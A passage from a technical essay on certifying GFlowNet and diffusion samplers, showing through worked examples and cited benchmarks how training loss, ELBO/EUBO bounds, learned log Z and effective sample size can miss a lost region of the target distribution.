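With C = 50 and L = 0.0001, for example, TV is at most 0.05. To use this bound as a certificate, the checker needs C, which depends on ν. But ν depends on the target's probabilities, which are what the checker wants to know. Hu and colleagues call ν "infeasible in practice". They also prove versions of the bound for losses on states and steps, where the mass factor can exceed 2 because one trajectory contains many states and steps.

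### A lost region with almost no loss

Suppose that, in the two-region example, each object can be built in only one order and the network trains on its own draws. All but about one in a million draws come from region A, so Z_θ settles at 0.9 Z, the total reward of A. Every object in A then balances, even though the sampler draws it too often. Objects in B have a log ratio of −11.6, but the sampler almost never draws them.

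A's surplus equals B's shortfall, so ν gives each region one half. The coverage ratio is 0.5 divided by one millionth, or 500,000, and the mass factor is 0.2. The first row of the table shows this result, and each of the other rows changes one thing.

| Sampler's probability for B | Share of B in training | L | C | Bound | True symmetric KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁵ | 1.64 | 1.16 |
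| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 3.60 | 2.54 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.67 | 50 | 1.64 | 1.16 |

The bound is quite good in all three rows and would not mislead someone who knew C, but L alone is misleading. L is 200,000 times smaller in the second row than in the first, even though the sampler has lost B more thoroughly.

The third row uses the same sampler as the first, but a hundredth of the training objects come from B. The product of C and L is unchanged, and so is the bound, but the error now appears in the loss. A batch of 1,000 objects contains about ten from B, so a developer would see at once that something is wrong.

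With the sampler's own draws, 999 out of 1,000 such batches contain nothing from B and have a loss of exactly zero. The expected loss of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ comes entirely from the remaining batches. If a million draws in a row have zero loss, we can be 95 per cent confident that unbalanced trajectories make up at most three in a million of the training distribution. This bound doesn't apply to their share of the target, and it doesn't limit the expected loss either, because a log ratio can be arbitrarily large. Hu and colleagues' theorem concerns the expected loss, and they make the related point that good coverage alone does not justify replacing that expectation with the average over a finite sample.

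Something very similar happened in experiments by Lei and colleagues on a four-dimensional grid with 32 cells along each side, where nearly all the reward lies in sixteen equal corner regions. Networks trained with trajectory balance and with flow matching, a loss that compares the flow into and out of each state, ended with a TV of 0.9375 in all five runs. That is 15/16, the value for a sampler that fills one corner correctly and misses the other fifteen. Detailed balance did much better on the same grid, with a measured TV of 0.34. By my calculation, exact draws would have scored about 0.31 because of counting noise. Yet the networks that missed fifteen corners had smoother loss curves than networks trained on a grid with 16 cells along each side, which kept finding new corners and whose loss could jump with each discovery.

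In longer runs on 14-letter RNA strings, the trajectory balance loss kept falling while the network became less likely to find new high-reward strings. A variant that kept finding them had a higher loss late in training. I think this is the paper's most practical warning, because a developer comparing the two loss curves would probably have picked the wrong network.

### What draws from the target would add

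Lei and colleagues also give a certificate that needs only a finite number of trajectories. A checker draws n trajectories from the sampler, and k more by drawing objects from the target and building orders from the backward policy. If h lies between −c and c on all of them, then with confidence 1 − 2α,

TV ≤ e^(2c) − 1 + ln(1/α)/k + ln(1/α)/n.

With c = 0.02 and a thousand trajectories of each kind, this limits TV to 0.048 at 95 per cent confidence. The formula doesn't include the size of the space.

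Draws from the target can reveal a region that the sampler's own draws miss. In the two-region example, thirty target draws would include at least one from B with a probability of about 96 per cent. But someone checking a sampler on a hard problem has no target draws. Lei and colleagues could use the true distribution in their grid experiments, but for the RNA strings they used a list of the 10,000 highest-reward strings found so far, out of about 268 million possible strings.

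A list like that supports only the narrower conclusion that the sampler has the right relative probabilities within the list. They add that the result extends to the whole space if the list holds nearly all the reward and Z_θ matches the list's total. The second condition is easy to check, but checking it doesn't reveal the problem here. If the list consists of all of region A, Z_θ matches its total reward exactly, because the network learned Z_θ from A. Only the first condition fails, and checking it requires knowing about B.

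### How much a flow error matters

The theorems so far treat the log ratios as given. da Silva and colleagues asked how much damage an error does depending on where it sits in the construction. They start from a perfectly balanced network with total flow F, add a surplus δ at one state, send it to one of the next states, and let it spread to everything that can be built from there. If D is the set of finished objects that the surplus can reach, then

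δ/(F + δ) · (1 − p(D)) ≤ TV ≤ δ/(F + δ) · (1 − smallest p(x) in D).

Suppose a step leads to half the target's probability and carries 10 per cent too much flow. The surplus is 5 per cent of the total flow, and the total variation distance (TV) is between 0.024 and 0.048. If the step leads to a thousandth of the target's probability, the same relative excess gives a TV of about 0.0001. The log ratio is 0.095 in both cases, so a loss that weights every step equally gives both errors the same penalty. Errors near the start of a construction can do the most harm because more of the flow passes through the early steps.

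As Hu and colleagues note, this describes a particular disturbance of a balanced network and is not a general bound for a network with a given training loss. It also hasn't led to a reliably better loss. Da Silva and colleagues reweighted detailed balance by how many finished objects each step can lead to, which sped up training on two of their four benchmarks and made little difference on the others. This weighting had the highest error of all the methods on Lei and colleagues' two four-dimensional grids, with TVs of about 0.94 and 0.96.

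### Targets that a network cannot represent

Some errors remain however long the network trains. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node's description using those of its neighbours. Two nodes whose surroundings look the same at every round end up with identical descriptions. The 1-WL test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart, has the same limitation. If the endpoints of two possible new edges match in this way, the network has to give both edges equal probability, even when they lead to different graphs with different rewards.

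Da Silva and colleagues prove that in such a case no network of this kind can reach a TV of zero, provided that each graph has only one building order and that the total rewards reachable through the two edges differ. They then built an example. The starting graph has eight nodes, each with three neighbours, so all nodes look alike. Adding one edge gives a finished graph with a reward of 0.1, and adding another gives a graph of a different shape with a reward of 0.9. The standard network could only choose between them with equal probability, and its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. (The paper labels this an L1 error, but 0.4 is the TV between the two distributions.)

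A modified network learned the target accurately when it also received a description of the graph that adding each edge would produce. The problem does not arise for distributions over trees if the construction grows a single tree edge by edge. Distinct node labels also break ties, so a causal graph over named variables should be safe if the network receives the names as input.

This kind of failure is easier to notice than a lost region. If training visits both graphs equally often, the average of h² cannot fall below 1.2, so the loss stops well above zero. In a larger problem, though, such ties might affect only a few training trajectories and leave a remaining loss too small to notice.

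### Errors that leave the gradient at zero

Training usually stops when the loss no longer falls, which means that its gradient is close to zero. Hu and colleagues split the log ratios into two parts to find out what this implies. A small change in the network's parameters could reduce the first part, which determines the gradient. The second part is what remains after the best such change, in a linear approximation. It is orthogonal to every change that the parameters can make to the log ratios, so it contributes nothing to the gradient.

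The example with two finished graphs shows the second part on its own. The network gives each graph a probability of one half, and Z_θ settles at 0.6 although the true Z is 1. The log ratios are then ln 3 for the graph with the low reward and −ln 3 for the other. To bring both to zero, training would have to lower the first and raise the second. But changing Z_θ moves both in the same direction, and the network must give the two edges the same probability, so the gradient is exactly zero while the TV is 0.4.

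Their theorem for this situation is

KL(q||p) + KL(p||q) ≤ m · ( √C · ε + (K/λ) · |gradient| ).

ε is the largest root-mean-square size that the uncorrectable part can have under the training distribution. K is an upper bound on how strongly the parameters affect h where the sampler's errors are. λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect h on the training distribution. In the two-graph example, m is 0.8, C is 1 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.10, so the bound is 0.88 nats, which is also the true value.

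If the program stores a separate number for every state and action instead of using a network, ε is zero. Under the theorem's conditions, a zero gradient then means exact sampling. But a small gradient can still accompany a large error. In the two-region example, with one adjustable number for the choice between A and B and another for Z_θ, the gradient is only about 0.00001 because B is so rarely sampled, but λ is about one millionth for the same reason. Dividing the gradient by λ gives 11.6, and the bound is 2.8 nats, compared with a true value of 1.16. A developer who knew only the loss or only the gradient would think that training had finished.

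*Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* gives a formula for the forward policy's Fisher matrix in the stored-number case. Each state contributes in proportion to how often the sampler visits it, and choices that are almost certain contribute little. Both effects make it harder for the sampler to recover a lost region, because the few draws that reach the region provide almost no correction.

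Results on training speed also depend on coverage. Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, proves that the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target to its probability under the training distribution. In the two-region example, that ratio is 100,000. Yu's loss squares the difference between the flow ratio and one, whereas the usual loss squares the logarithm of the ratio. A trajectory with almost no flow therefore has a loss of only about 1 under Yu's definition, while the usual loss would be 135 for an object in B. Results for one loss don't automatically apply to the other.

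For the usual loss, Hu and colleagues prove that the symmetric KL falls towards a floor set by ε. The excess above that floor shrinks like one over the square root of the number of training steps, so halving it takes about four times as many steps. The result holds if C stays bounded and λ stays away from zero throughout training, and if the training distribution does not shift too quickly as the network changes. They acknowledge that these conditions still need verification in practice, particularly for neural networks.

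## Estimating and bounding the normalizing constant

Without log Z, a checker cannot compute the reverse KL, but can compute its other term, the average of log w(x) over the sampler's own draws. This average is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), where "evidence" means Z. Averaging log w(x) over draws from the target instead gives an upper bound on log Z, the EUBO. The gap between the two bounds measures how far the sampler is from its target. The ELBO needs only a batch of the sampler's draws, but the EUBO needs exact draws from the target, which are hard to get.

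### Two averages of the same log weight

Over the sampler's draws, the weights average to Z because q cancels:

Σ q(x) · R(x)/q(x) = Σ R(x) = Z,

provided q gives every object some probability. By Jensen's inequality, an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. The average of log w(x) over draws from q is therefore at most log Z. To see how far below log Z it lies, recall that log w(x) = log Z − log(q(x)/p(x)). Averaging this over the sampler's draws gives

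ELBO = log Z − KL(q||p),

and averaging it over the target's draws gives

EUBO = log Z + KL(p||q).

So log Z lies between the bounds, and the width of the interval is the symmetric KL. Pinsker's inequality, from the previous section, then gives

TV ≤ ½ · √(EUBO − ELBO).

The earlier sampler, which drew the three causal graphs with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and had a TV of 0.3, has an ELBO of −5.55 and an EUBO of −4.97. The true log Z is −5.30. The gap of 0.58 nats between the two bounds guarantees a TV of at most 0.38. Guaranteeing a TV of at most 0.1 would require a gap of at most 0.04 nats.

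Most developers have only the ELBO, which equals log Z minus the sampler's reverse KL to the target. They can use it to compare samplers of the same target, because log Z is constant and any difference in ELBO comes from the reverse KL. But they can't judge from the ELBO alone whether the better sampler is close to the target. If the ELBO is −5,000, the reverse KL is 0 when log Z is −5,000 and 1,000 when log Z is −4,000.

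The comparison also has the weakness of reverse KL, which penalizes a sampler only lightly for missing much of the target. If a sampler matches the target exactly on one part and never samples outside it, its ELBO is below the log normalizing constant by −ln(that part's probability). The gap is 0.105 nats if the sampler misses a tenth of the target, 0.69 if it misses half, and 4.6 if it misses 99 per cent. In a space with many dimensions, a slightly blurry sampler that covers the whole target can easily have a larger gap.

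### Looser bounds for samplers that build in steps

Because a GFlowNet's q(x) is often too hard to compute, developers usually work with the weight of a whole trajectory:

w(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ | x) / P_F(τ).

These weights also average to Z over the sampler's trajectories, because the backward probabilities for each object add up to 1. Both derivations still hold, but the divergences are now between distributions over trajectories. These are at least as large as the divergences over objects, so the lower bound can be lower and the upper bound higher. The interval still contains log Z and its width still bounds TV, but some of that width may not come from errors in q(x).

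The earlier graph with two arrows illustrates the looseness. Its reward was 2, and the forward policy gave its two orders probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, which made q(x) exactly right. If the backward policy gives each order a probability of 1/2 instead of the matching 3/4 and 1/4, the trajectory weights are 33 and 100 instead of 50 and 50. The average log weight is then 3.78 over the sampler's trajectories and 4.06 over the target's, while log Z is ln 50, or 3.91. If every graph had a mismatch of this size, the interval for a perfect sampler would be 0.27 nats wide, and the checker could guarantee only that the TV is at most 0.26.

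Averaging P_F/P_B over several backward trajectories per object before taking the logarithm can tighten the EUBO. Doing the same for the ELBO is unsafe, because the downward bias in the estimated log q(x) can push the ELBO above log Z, so that it is no longer a lower bound.

### Weighted and learned estimates of log Z

Averaging the weights before taking the logarithm gives the importance-weighted estimate,

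log Ẑ = log( (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)) / n ).

With a single draw, the expected value of log Ẑ is the ELBO, and with more draws it rises towards log Z. Ẑ itself is unbiased, but as Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) explain in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, an unbiased estimate can be far too low in nearly every run if a few enormous values raise the average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that log Ẑ exceeds log Z by more than b nats is below e^(−b), so it is more than five nats too high in fewer than one run in a hundred, but there is no such limit on underestimates. The paper calls an estimate with these properties a stochastic lower bound.

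In the two-region example, an object in A has a weight of about 0.9 Z and an object in B has a weight of 100,000 Z. With 10,000 draws, the sampler misses B in 99 per cent of runs, so all the weights are equal and the estimate is 0.9 Z, which is 0.105 nats too low. In almost all the other runs, a single draw lands in B and raises the estimate to 10.9 Z, which is 2.4 nats too high. The average over all runs is exactly Z, though no single run gives that value. Effective sample size, which a later section covers, measures how unequal the weights are, so it would take its maximum value in the 99 per cent of runs that miss B.

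A GFlowNet trained with trajectory balance also learns an estimate of log Z, written log Z_θ. Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling* that the average loss on a batch is the mean squared difference between the log weights and log Z_θ. This loss is smallest when log Z_θ equals the mean log weight, which is the ELBO over trajectories when the network trains on its own draws. Z_θ therefore settled at 0.9 Z in the two-region example, so log Z_θ was again 0.105 nats too low.

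The developer's three values for log Z agree to several decimal places, but all three are wrong by the same amount. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because they come from the same kind of draws. Grosse and colleagues relay the statistician Iain Murray's observation that even seemingly very different methods can give nearly the same value with high confidence and all be far from the truth.

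Disagreement between log Z_θ and the ELBO is more informative than agreement. Suppose the sampler is unchanged, but 1% of the training objects come from B. The best log Z_θ is then 0.116 nats above the ELBO, which cannot happen with an exact sampler because all its log weights are equal. But log Z_θ is no longer a lower bound on log Z. If half the training objects came from B, it would settle 5.7 nats above log Z.

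### An exact posterior sample from simulated data

Draws from the target would reveal the lost region. Nine in ten would have a log weight 0.105 nats below log Z and one in ten would have a log weight 11.5 nats above it, so the EUBO exceeds log Z by 1.056 nats. Grosse and colleagues explain that an upper bound is harder to get because it requires showing that no regions of high probability have been missed, whereas a lower bound only requires finding such regions.

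A checker who can choose the data can draw the unknown from the prior and then simulate a data set from that value. The value is then an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior for that data set.

The three graphs show why. In 100,000 simulations, a program draws the graph with no arrow (prior 0.50, likelihood 0.002) about 50,000 times, and about 100 of those simulations produce exactly the observed data. It draws each of the other graphs (prior 0.25, likelihood 0.008) about 25,000 times, and about 200 of those simulations produce the observed data. So among the 500 simulations that match the data, the graphs appear in the proportions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which are their posterior probabilities. The same reasoning applies to every possible data set, so the graph behind any simulated data set is a draw from that data set's posterior, and the simulation doesn't need to match the observed data.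 Simulation-based calibration, the subject of a later section, relies on the same fact.

A network that takes the data set as an input can be checked this way without extra tools. For each simulated data set, the checker computes log w at the value that generated the data and subtracts its average over some draws from the sampler. The mean difference over many data sets estimates the average symmetric KL.

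The number of simulated data sets matters because each comes with only one exact sample. (Running MCMC from that sample gives more, but they are correlated with it.) If the posterior has the two-region shape, the exact sample lies in A nine times out of ten, and the difference is then zero. With 1,000 data sets of this kind, about 100 of the samples would lie in B, and the mean difference would be 1.16 nats with a standard error of about 0.11, which is large enough to detect easily. But if the sampler got the posterior wrong in this way for only one data set in a thousand, the difference would average about 0.001 nats over all data sets, and a check with 1,000 of them would have only a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

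### Annealing in both directions

An exact sample can also give an accurate value of log Z that doesn't depend on the amortized sampler. One option is the harmonic mean estimator, which averages 1/likelihood over posterior samples to get an unbiased estimate of 1/Z. Grosse and colleagues point out that if the samples are only approximate, the resulting estimate of log Z is no longer an upper bound and may be too low, because the sampler may have missed a region. They add that even with exact samples, the bound can be extremely poor because the estimator goes from the posterior to the much wider prior in one step.

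Their method, bidirectional Monte Carlo, replaces the jump with many small steps. It builds on annealed importance sampling, which uses a sequence of distributions between prior and posterior:

f_t(x) = prior(x) · likelihood(x)^β_t, with β_t rising from 0 to 1.

The forward run begins with a draw from the prior and a weight of 1. At each stage, the program multiplies the weight by f_t(x)/f_(t−1)(x), which is the likelihood raised to a small power, and then moves x with an MCMC step that leaves the current distribution unchanged. The final weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, and its logarithm is a stochastic lower bound on log Z.

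The reverse run starts from the exact posterior sample and goes through the same distributions with β falling from 1 to 0. Its final weight is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, so the negative log of that weight is a stochastic upper bound on log Z. The two bounds converge on log Z as more intermediate distributions are added. Sequential Monte Carlo also works in both directions. It adds data points one at a time, periodically copying the samples with high weights, and in reverse it removes the data points one at a time.

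The small steps help because neighbouring distributions overlap. von Klitzing, Blessing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport*, use the same principle to train samplers for molecules. They limit the KL divergence between successive distributions, which they note lets them estimate each intermediate constant with low variance, unlike the target's own Z. These low-variance estimates can still be wrong, because if the network loses a region at an early stage, its draws for all later stages will lack that region too.

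Grosse and colleagues treat log Z as known once the two bounds agree to within about one nat, because an error of a few nats rarely matters when comparing statistical models. That tolerance is too coarse for checking a sampler. Someone who knows log Z to within one nat could compare it with the ELBO and still not notice that the sampler had lost 60 per cent of the target, since that loss lowers the ELBO by only 0.92 nats. They would need to know log Z to within a tenth of a nat to detect the loss of region B this way.

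The gap between the two runs also measures sampling error. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, prove that its expected value is at least the symmetric KL between the posterior and the forward run's final samples. The proof uses the trajectory argument above, with forward runs corresponding to the forward policy and reverse runs to an exact draw followed by the backward policy. The gap could be much larger than this KL because it compares whole runs and not just their end points. They tested this on grids of 49 cells, where they could calculate both quantities exactly.

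| Target on the 7 × 7 grid | True symmetric KL | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random, fairly even | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Random, very uneven | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| Four regions with a barrier between them | 1.09 | 1.18 |

The gap was more than ten times too large when the sampler was good, but close to the true value when the sampler assigned the wrong probabilities to separate regions. A small gap still indicates a good sampler, and a large gap in these tests came mostly from real errors in the final samples.

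### Real data come without the answer

The value that generated a real data set is unknown, so none of these upper bounds applies to it. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams wrote in 2015 that they knew of no way to get an accurate upper bound on real data. The 2016 paper offers a workaround called BREAD. The user estimates the model's hyperparameters, such as the noise level, from the real data, then simulates data with those values. The reverse run starts from the simulated parameters after some MCMC steps, which should bring them close to an exact posterior sample. The user then runs forward annealing on both the real and the simulated data with increasing numbers of steps, and checks that the lower bounds level off similarly.

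In a regression example, the curves for real and simulated data leveled off at about the same rate. Starting the reverse run after 10 MCMC steps or after 10,000 made no noticeable difference. The method also uncovered a bug in WebPPL, a programming language for Bayesian models. But Grosse and colleagues call the comparison of curves a heuristic and say they would prefer a stronger test. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the hyperparameters come from approximate inference on the real data. If that inference has missed a region, the simulated data sets will all resemble those from the regions it found. The forward runs on the real data may miss the same region, so the forward curves could still match.

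Replacing the exact sample with an approximate one destroys the guarantee. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka proposed a version in which the reverse run starts from a reference distribution that the user chooses. Grosse and colleagues give a small example in which the target gives one of two outcomes a probability of 0.9, the sampler gives it 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.1, and the supposed divergence is negative, at −0.88. In the two-region example, a reference that covers only A would give an "upper bound" equal to the lower one, so the interval would have zero width even though the sampler was missing a tenth of the target. An EUBO computed from a long MCMC run that never left A would have the same problem.

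### Both bounds in benchmarks

*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduced the EUBO, which other researchers had already used as a training objective, to sampler benchmarks. The study compared twelve samplers on targets that included mixtures of known distributions, which are easy to sample exactly. Several were diffusion samplers, which start from noise and move a point to its final position in many small random steps. The sequence of positions corresponds to the building sequence, so the bounds for these samplers are loose in the way described above.

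One target was a mixture of 40 equally likely Gaussian peaks in 50 dimensions, with a log Z of zero. The simplest method, which fits a single Gaussian, had an ELBO of −3.69. This is −ln 40, the value a sampler would get by covering one peak perfectly and missing the other 39. A method that fits a mixture of Gaussians had an ELBO of −1.715, and its weighted estimate of log Z was also off by 1.715 on average. The two figures match because both correspond to covering about seven of the 40 peaks. These two methods had the highest ELBOs on this target. A diffusion method called MCD reached peaks throughout the mixture but had an ELBO of −185.

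The upper bounds were 164 for the single Gaussian, 240 for the fitted mixture and 44 for MCD. The EUBO therefore detected the collapsed samplers, but it ranked the fitted mixture as worse than the single Gaussian even though the mixture covered more peaks. Like forward KL, the EUBO depends on both how many peaks the sampler misses and how little probability it gives them.

Draws from the target allow a more direct estimate of the missing share. The inverse of the average of 1/w over these draws estimates Z, which can then be compared with the estimate from the sampler's own draws. In the two-region example, 1/w is 1/(0.9 Z) for nine target draws in ten and almost zero for the rest, so the average is 1/Z, as required. This is the harmonic mean estimator with the sampler in place of the prior, and it works here because a collapsed sampler is narrower than the target. For the fitted mixture,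 this estimate of log Z was off by only 0.05, while the weighted estimate from the sampler's own draws was 1.7 nats too low. The gap suggests that the sampler covered a little under a fifth of the target.

Loose bounds can also make comparisons between different kinds of sampler misleading. On a target made from a model of clothing images, the single Gaussian produced only one kind of image but still had a lower EUBO than most diffusion samplers. Blessing and colleagues attribute this to the extra looseness that the diffusion steps add to the bound. Choi and colleagues therefore report the bounds only for samplers that share the same diffusion process.

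The table gives results from their study and from *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025). Manywell is an artificial target with a very large number of separate peaks.

| Target | Sampler | ELBO | EUBO | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Gaussians, 2 dimensions | Trajectory balance, own draws | −2.29 | 273 | 275 |
| | With weighted replay | −2.37 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
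| 40 Gaussians, 5 dimensions | Trajectory balance, own draws | −5.19 | 3,157 | 3,162 |
| | With sequential Monte Carlo and weighted replay | −11.46 | 2.3 | 13.8 |
| Manywell, 32 dimensions | Trajectory balance, own draws | 160.69 | 252 | 92 |
| | With weighted replay | 162.84 | 166.30 | 3.46 |
| Manywell, 64 dimensions | Path integral sampler (PIS) | 321.87 | 2,026 | 1,704 |
| | Search-guided sampler (SGDS) | 320.25 | 336.51 | 16.3 |

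Weighted replay reuses stored samples during training in proportion to their importance weights. SGDS trains partly on samples found by MCMC chains, with a bonus for regions the network has learned poorly. Both methods widen the search and greatly lower the EUBO. In three of the four comparisons, the sampler with the far better EUBO has the worse ELBO, so choosing by the ELBO alone would have selected the collapsed sampler. A separate measure of the distance between sampled and true points agrees with the EUBO. On the two-dimensional mixture, weighted replay reduced this distance from 607 to 6.5.

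Bounds from different samplers of the same target can also be combined, since log Z is the same for all of them. Apart from sampling error, log Z for the 64-dimensional Manywell must lie between PIS's ELBO of 321.87 and SGDS's EUBO of 336.51. The reverse KL of PIS over its trajectories is therefore at most about 15 nats, while its forward KL is at least 1,689, so nearly all of the gap between its ELBO and EUBO comes from regions it rarely samples.

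Giving PIS the gradient of the target's log density at every step lowers its ELBO on this target to 300.57, but also lowers its EUBO to 347. This fits the findings of *No Trick, No Treat* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025), which tested several popular diffusion samplers without this gradient and found that most failed to cover even a simple target.

Intervals also tend to widen as the problem grows. Doubling the dimension of Manywell from 64 to 128 widened the SGDS interval from 16 nats to 70. The inequality TV ≤ ½·√width gives no guarantee in either case, because TV never exceeds 1 and the bound reaches 1 at a width of 4 nats. Even the two narrowest intervals in the table, at 3.25 and 3.46 nats, guarantee only that TV is at most 0.90 and 0.93. The samplers may be much better than that, because part of the width comes from the diffusion steps. These are all artificial targets for which exact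 draws are available. On the seven real-data targets in their benchmark, Blessing and colleagues could report only the ELBO.

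## Importance weights, effective sample size and reweighting

Besides estimating Z, importance weights can correct any average computed from the sampler's draws, so a developer may be able to reweight an imperfect sampler's draws instead of retraining it. The spread of the weights also gives a popular score for samplers, the effective sample size (ESS). Both the correction and the score are reliable only if the sampler has drawn from every region that matters.

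### Correcting an average

To estimate the target's average of some quantity h(x), a program draws x₁, …, xₙ from the sampler and computes

Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ), with w(x) = R(x)/q(x).

Statisticians call this self-normalized importance sampling. It doesn't require Z, because dividing every weight by Z would leave the ratio unchanged. Take the sampler that drew the three causal graphs with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and suppose that 1,000 draws contain each graph exactly as often as expected:

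| Graph | Draws | Weight per draw | Total weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow | 200 | 0.0050 | 1 | 0.2 |
| X → Y | 700 | 0.0029 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Y → X | 100 | 0.0200 | 2 | 0.4 |

The shares are the true posterior probabilities, although the sampler's own frequencies were badly wrong.

The correction is valid in the limit of many draws if the sampler can produce every object that has nonzero probability under the target, and if the program computes R and q correctly. With finitely many draws, the correction has a small bias of order 1/n (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*). Noise is usually a bigger problem. Each Y → X draw above counts seven times as much as an X → Y draw, so a chance excess of ten Y → X draws would shift the result noticeably.

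### Effective sample size

ESS measures how much precision the uneven weights cost. Suppose the values h(xᵢ) are independent with variance σ², and treat the weights as fixed. The weighted average then has variance σ² · Σw² / (Σw)², while a plain average of m exact draws has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

Choi and colleagues credit this approximation to Kong (1992). It ranges from 1, when a single draw has all the weight, to n, when all weights are equal. In the example it is 493, so the 1,000 draws are about as informative as 500 exact ones.

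The weights are random and related to h, so the number of exact draws that the sample is equivalent to depends on the quantity being estimated. By the standard large-sample variance formula, the 1,000 draws are equivalent to 372 exact draws for estimating the probability of Y → X, and to 795 for estimating the probability of no arrow.

As the number of draws grows, ESS as a fraction of n approaches

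(average of w under q)² / (average of w² under q) = Z / (average of w under p).

The two sides are equal because averaging w · w over the sampler's draws gives the same result as averaging w over the target's draws and multiplying by Z. Blessing and colleagues call the estimate from the sampler's draws the reverse ESS and the estimate from the target's draws the forward ESS. Both estimate the same number as long as q is positive wherever p is.

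That number would be an excellent certificate if a checker knew it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

TV ≤ ½ · √(1/ESS − 1),

with ESS as a fraction, so a true ESS of 99 per cent guarantees a TV of at most 0.05. What developers report, however, is nearly always the reverse estimate from a finite batch.

### A perfect score with a region missing

In the two-region example, the weights are 0.9 Z in A and 100,000 Z in B, so the average weight under the target is 0.9 × 0.9 Z + 0.1 × 100,000 Z, or about 10,001 Z. The true ESS is therefore 0.01 per cent, and 10,000 draws are worth about one exact draw.

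But in 99 per cent of runs, none of the 10,000 draws lands in B and the reported ESS is 100 per cent. In nearly all the other runs, a single draw lands in B and has 92 per cent of the total weight, which reduces the reported ESS to 1.2 draws. A developer would probably suspect a bug on seeing the lower figure, but it is more accurate than 100 per cent.

Thirty draws from the target would do far better, because they would very probably include one from B. The forward ESS would then be at most about 0.03 per cent. If the sampler gave B no probability, the reverse ESS would be 100 per cent even with infinitely many draws, and the forward ESS would be zero.

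In *Fixed-Point Neural Samplers on Discrete Spaces*, He, Blessing and colleagues (2026) report a real case that looks almost the same. They tested samplers on the Ising model, a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. At low temperature, the target has two equally probable regions, one with most spins up and one with most spins down. The table shows results for 625 spins. "Region error" is the TV between the sampler's split of draws across the two regions and the correct 50/50 split.

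| Sampler | Reported ESS | Region error | Error in log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDNS | 98.3% | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| PDNS | 98.8% | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| LEAPS | 0.0% | 0.023 | 10.7 |
| DIG-IN (their own) | 97.9% | 0.014 | 0.0008 |

MDNS and PDNS found only one of the two regions, and their error in log Z is ln 2, as expected when a sampler misses half the target. If the true ESS had been 98.3 per cent, TV could not have exceeded 0.07. Someone choosing by ESS would have picked PDNS over DIG-IN, even though DIG-IN covered both regions. LEAPS also divided its draws almost correctly between the regions, but its weights were so uneven that its ESS rounds to zero. A low reported ESS is good evidence of an error somewhere, but we can't tell from it whether the sampler has lost a region.

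### Larger problems

If an object consists of independent parts and the sampler draws each part independently, the weight of the whole is the product of the parts' weights, and its ESS fraction is the product of their ESS fractions. If each part has an ESS of 99 per cent, the ESS of the whole is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, with a hundred parts and about 0.004 per cent with a thousand. For the whole to have an ESS of 50 per cent with a thousand parts, each part would need an ESS of 99.93 per cent.

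The decline also shows up in measurements on real problems, which don't split up so neatly. von Klitzing and colleagues trained samplers for four molecules of increasing size. The table compares their method, CMT, with training on reverse KL, which is prone to mode collapse. The last column is the difference between the two EUBOs, which equals the extra forward KL of the sampler trained on reverse KL.

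| Molecule | Coordinates | ESS, CMT | ESS, reverse KL | Extra forward KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine dipeptide | 60 | 97.7% | 94.1% | 0.04 |
| Alanine tetrapeptide | 120 | 68.6% | 75.1% | 1.04 |
| Alanine hexapeptide | 180 | 29.6% | 21.8% | 4.25 |
| ELIL tetrapeptide | 219 | 26.1% | 1.3% | 15.5 |

CMT's ESS fell by almost three quarters from the smallest molecule to the largest, even though the two largest molecules got four and eight times as many energy evaluations as the smaller ones. If the coordinates were independent, CMT's ESS would correspond to 99.96 per cent per coordinate for the smallest molecule and about 99.4 per cent for the largest. At 99.4 per cent per coordinate, a problem with 1,000 coordinates would have an ESS of roughly 0.2 per cent. On the tetrapeptide with 120 coordinates, reverse KL had the higher ESS but was further from the target. Von Klitzing and colleagues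 therefore warn that reverse KL's ESS values aren't directly comparable with those of the other methods.

ESS depends on more than the number of variables. DIG-IN had an ESS above 97 per cent on 625 spins at all three temperatures tested, but only about 50 per cent on alanine dipeptide, which has 60 coordinates. When He and colleagues described the same molecule by the vectors between bonded atoms instead of by bond lengths and angles, the ESS fell to 10 per cent.

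Some averages can be good even when the ESS for the whole object is low. In the example with 1,000 parts, the TV for any single part is at most 0.05, so the unweighted draws give decent answers about that part. Reweighting 100,000 draws by the weights of whole objects would leave the equivalent of about four exact draws and make these answers much worse. Weighting by the ratio for that part alone would avoid this, but Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) note in *Yes, but Did It Work?* that the target's distribution over one coordinate is typically unknown.

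### How many draws a correction needs

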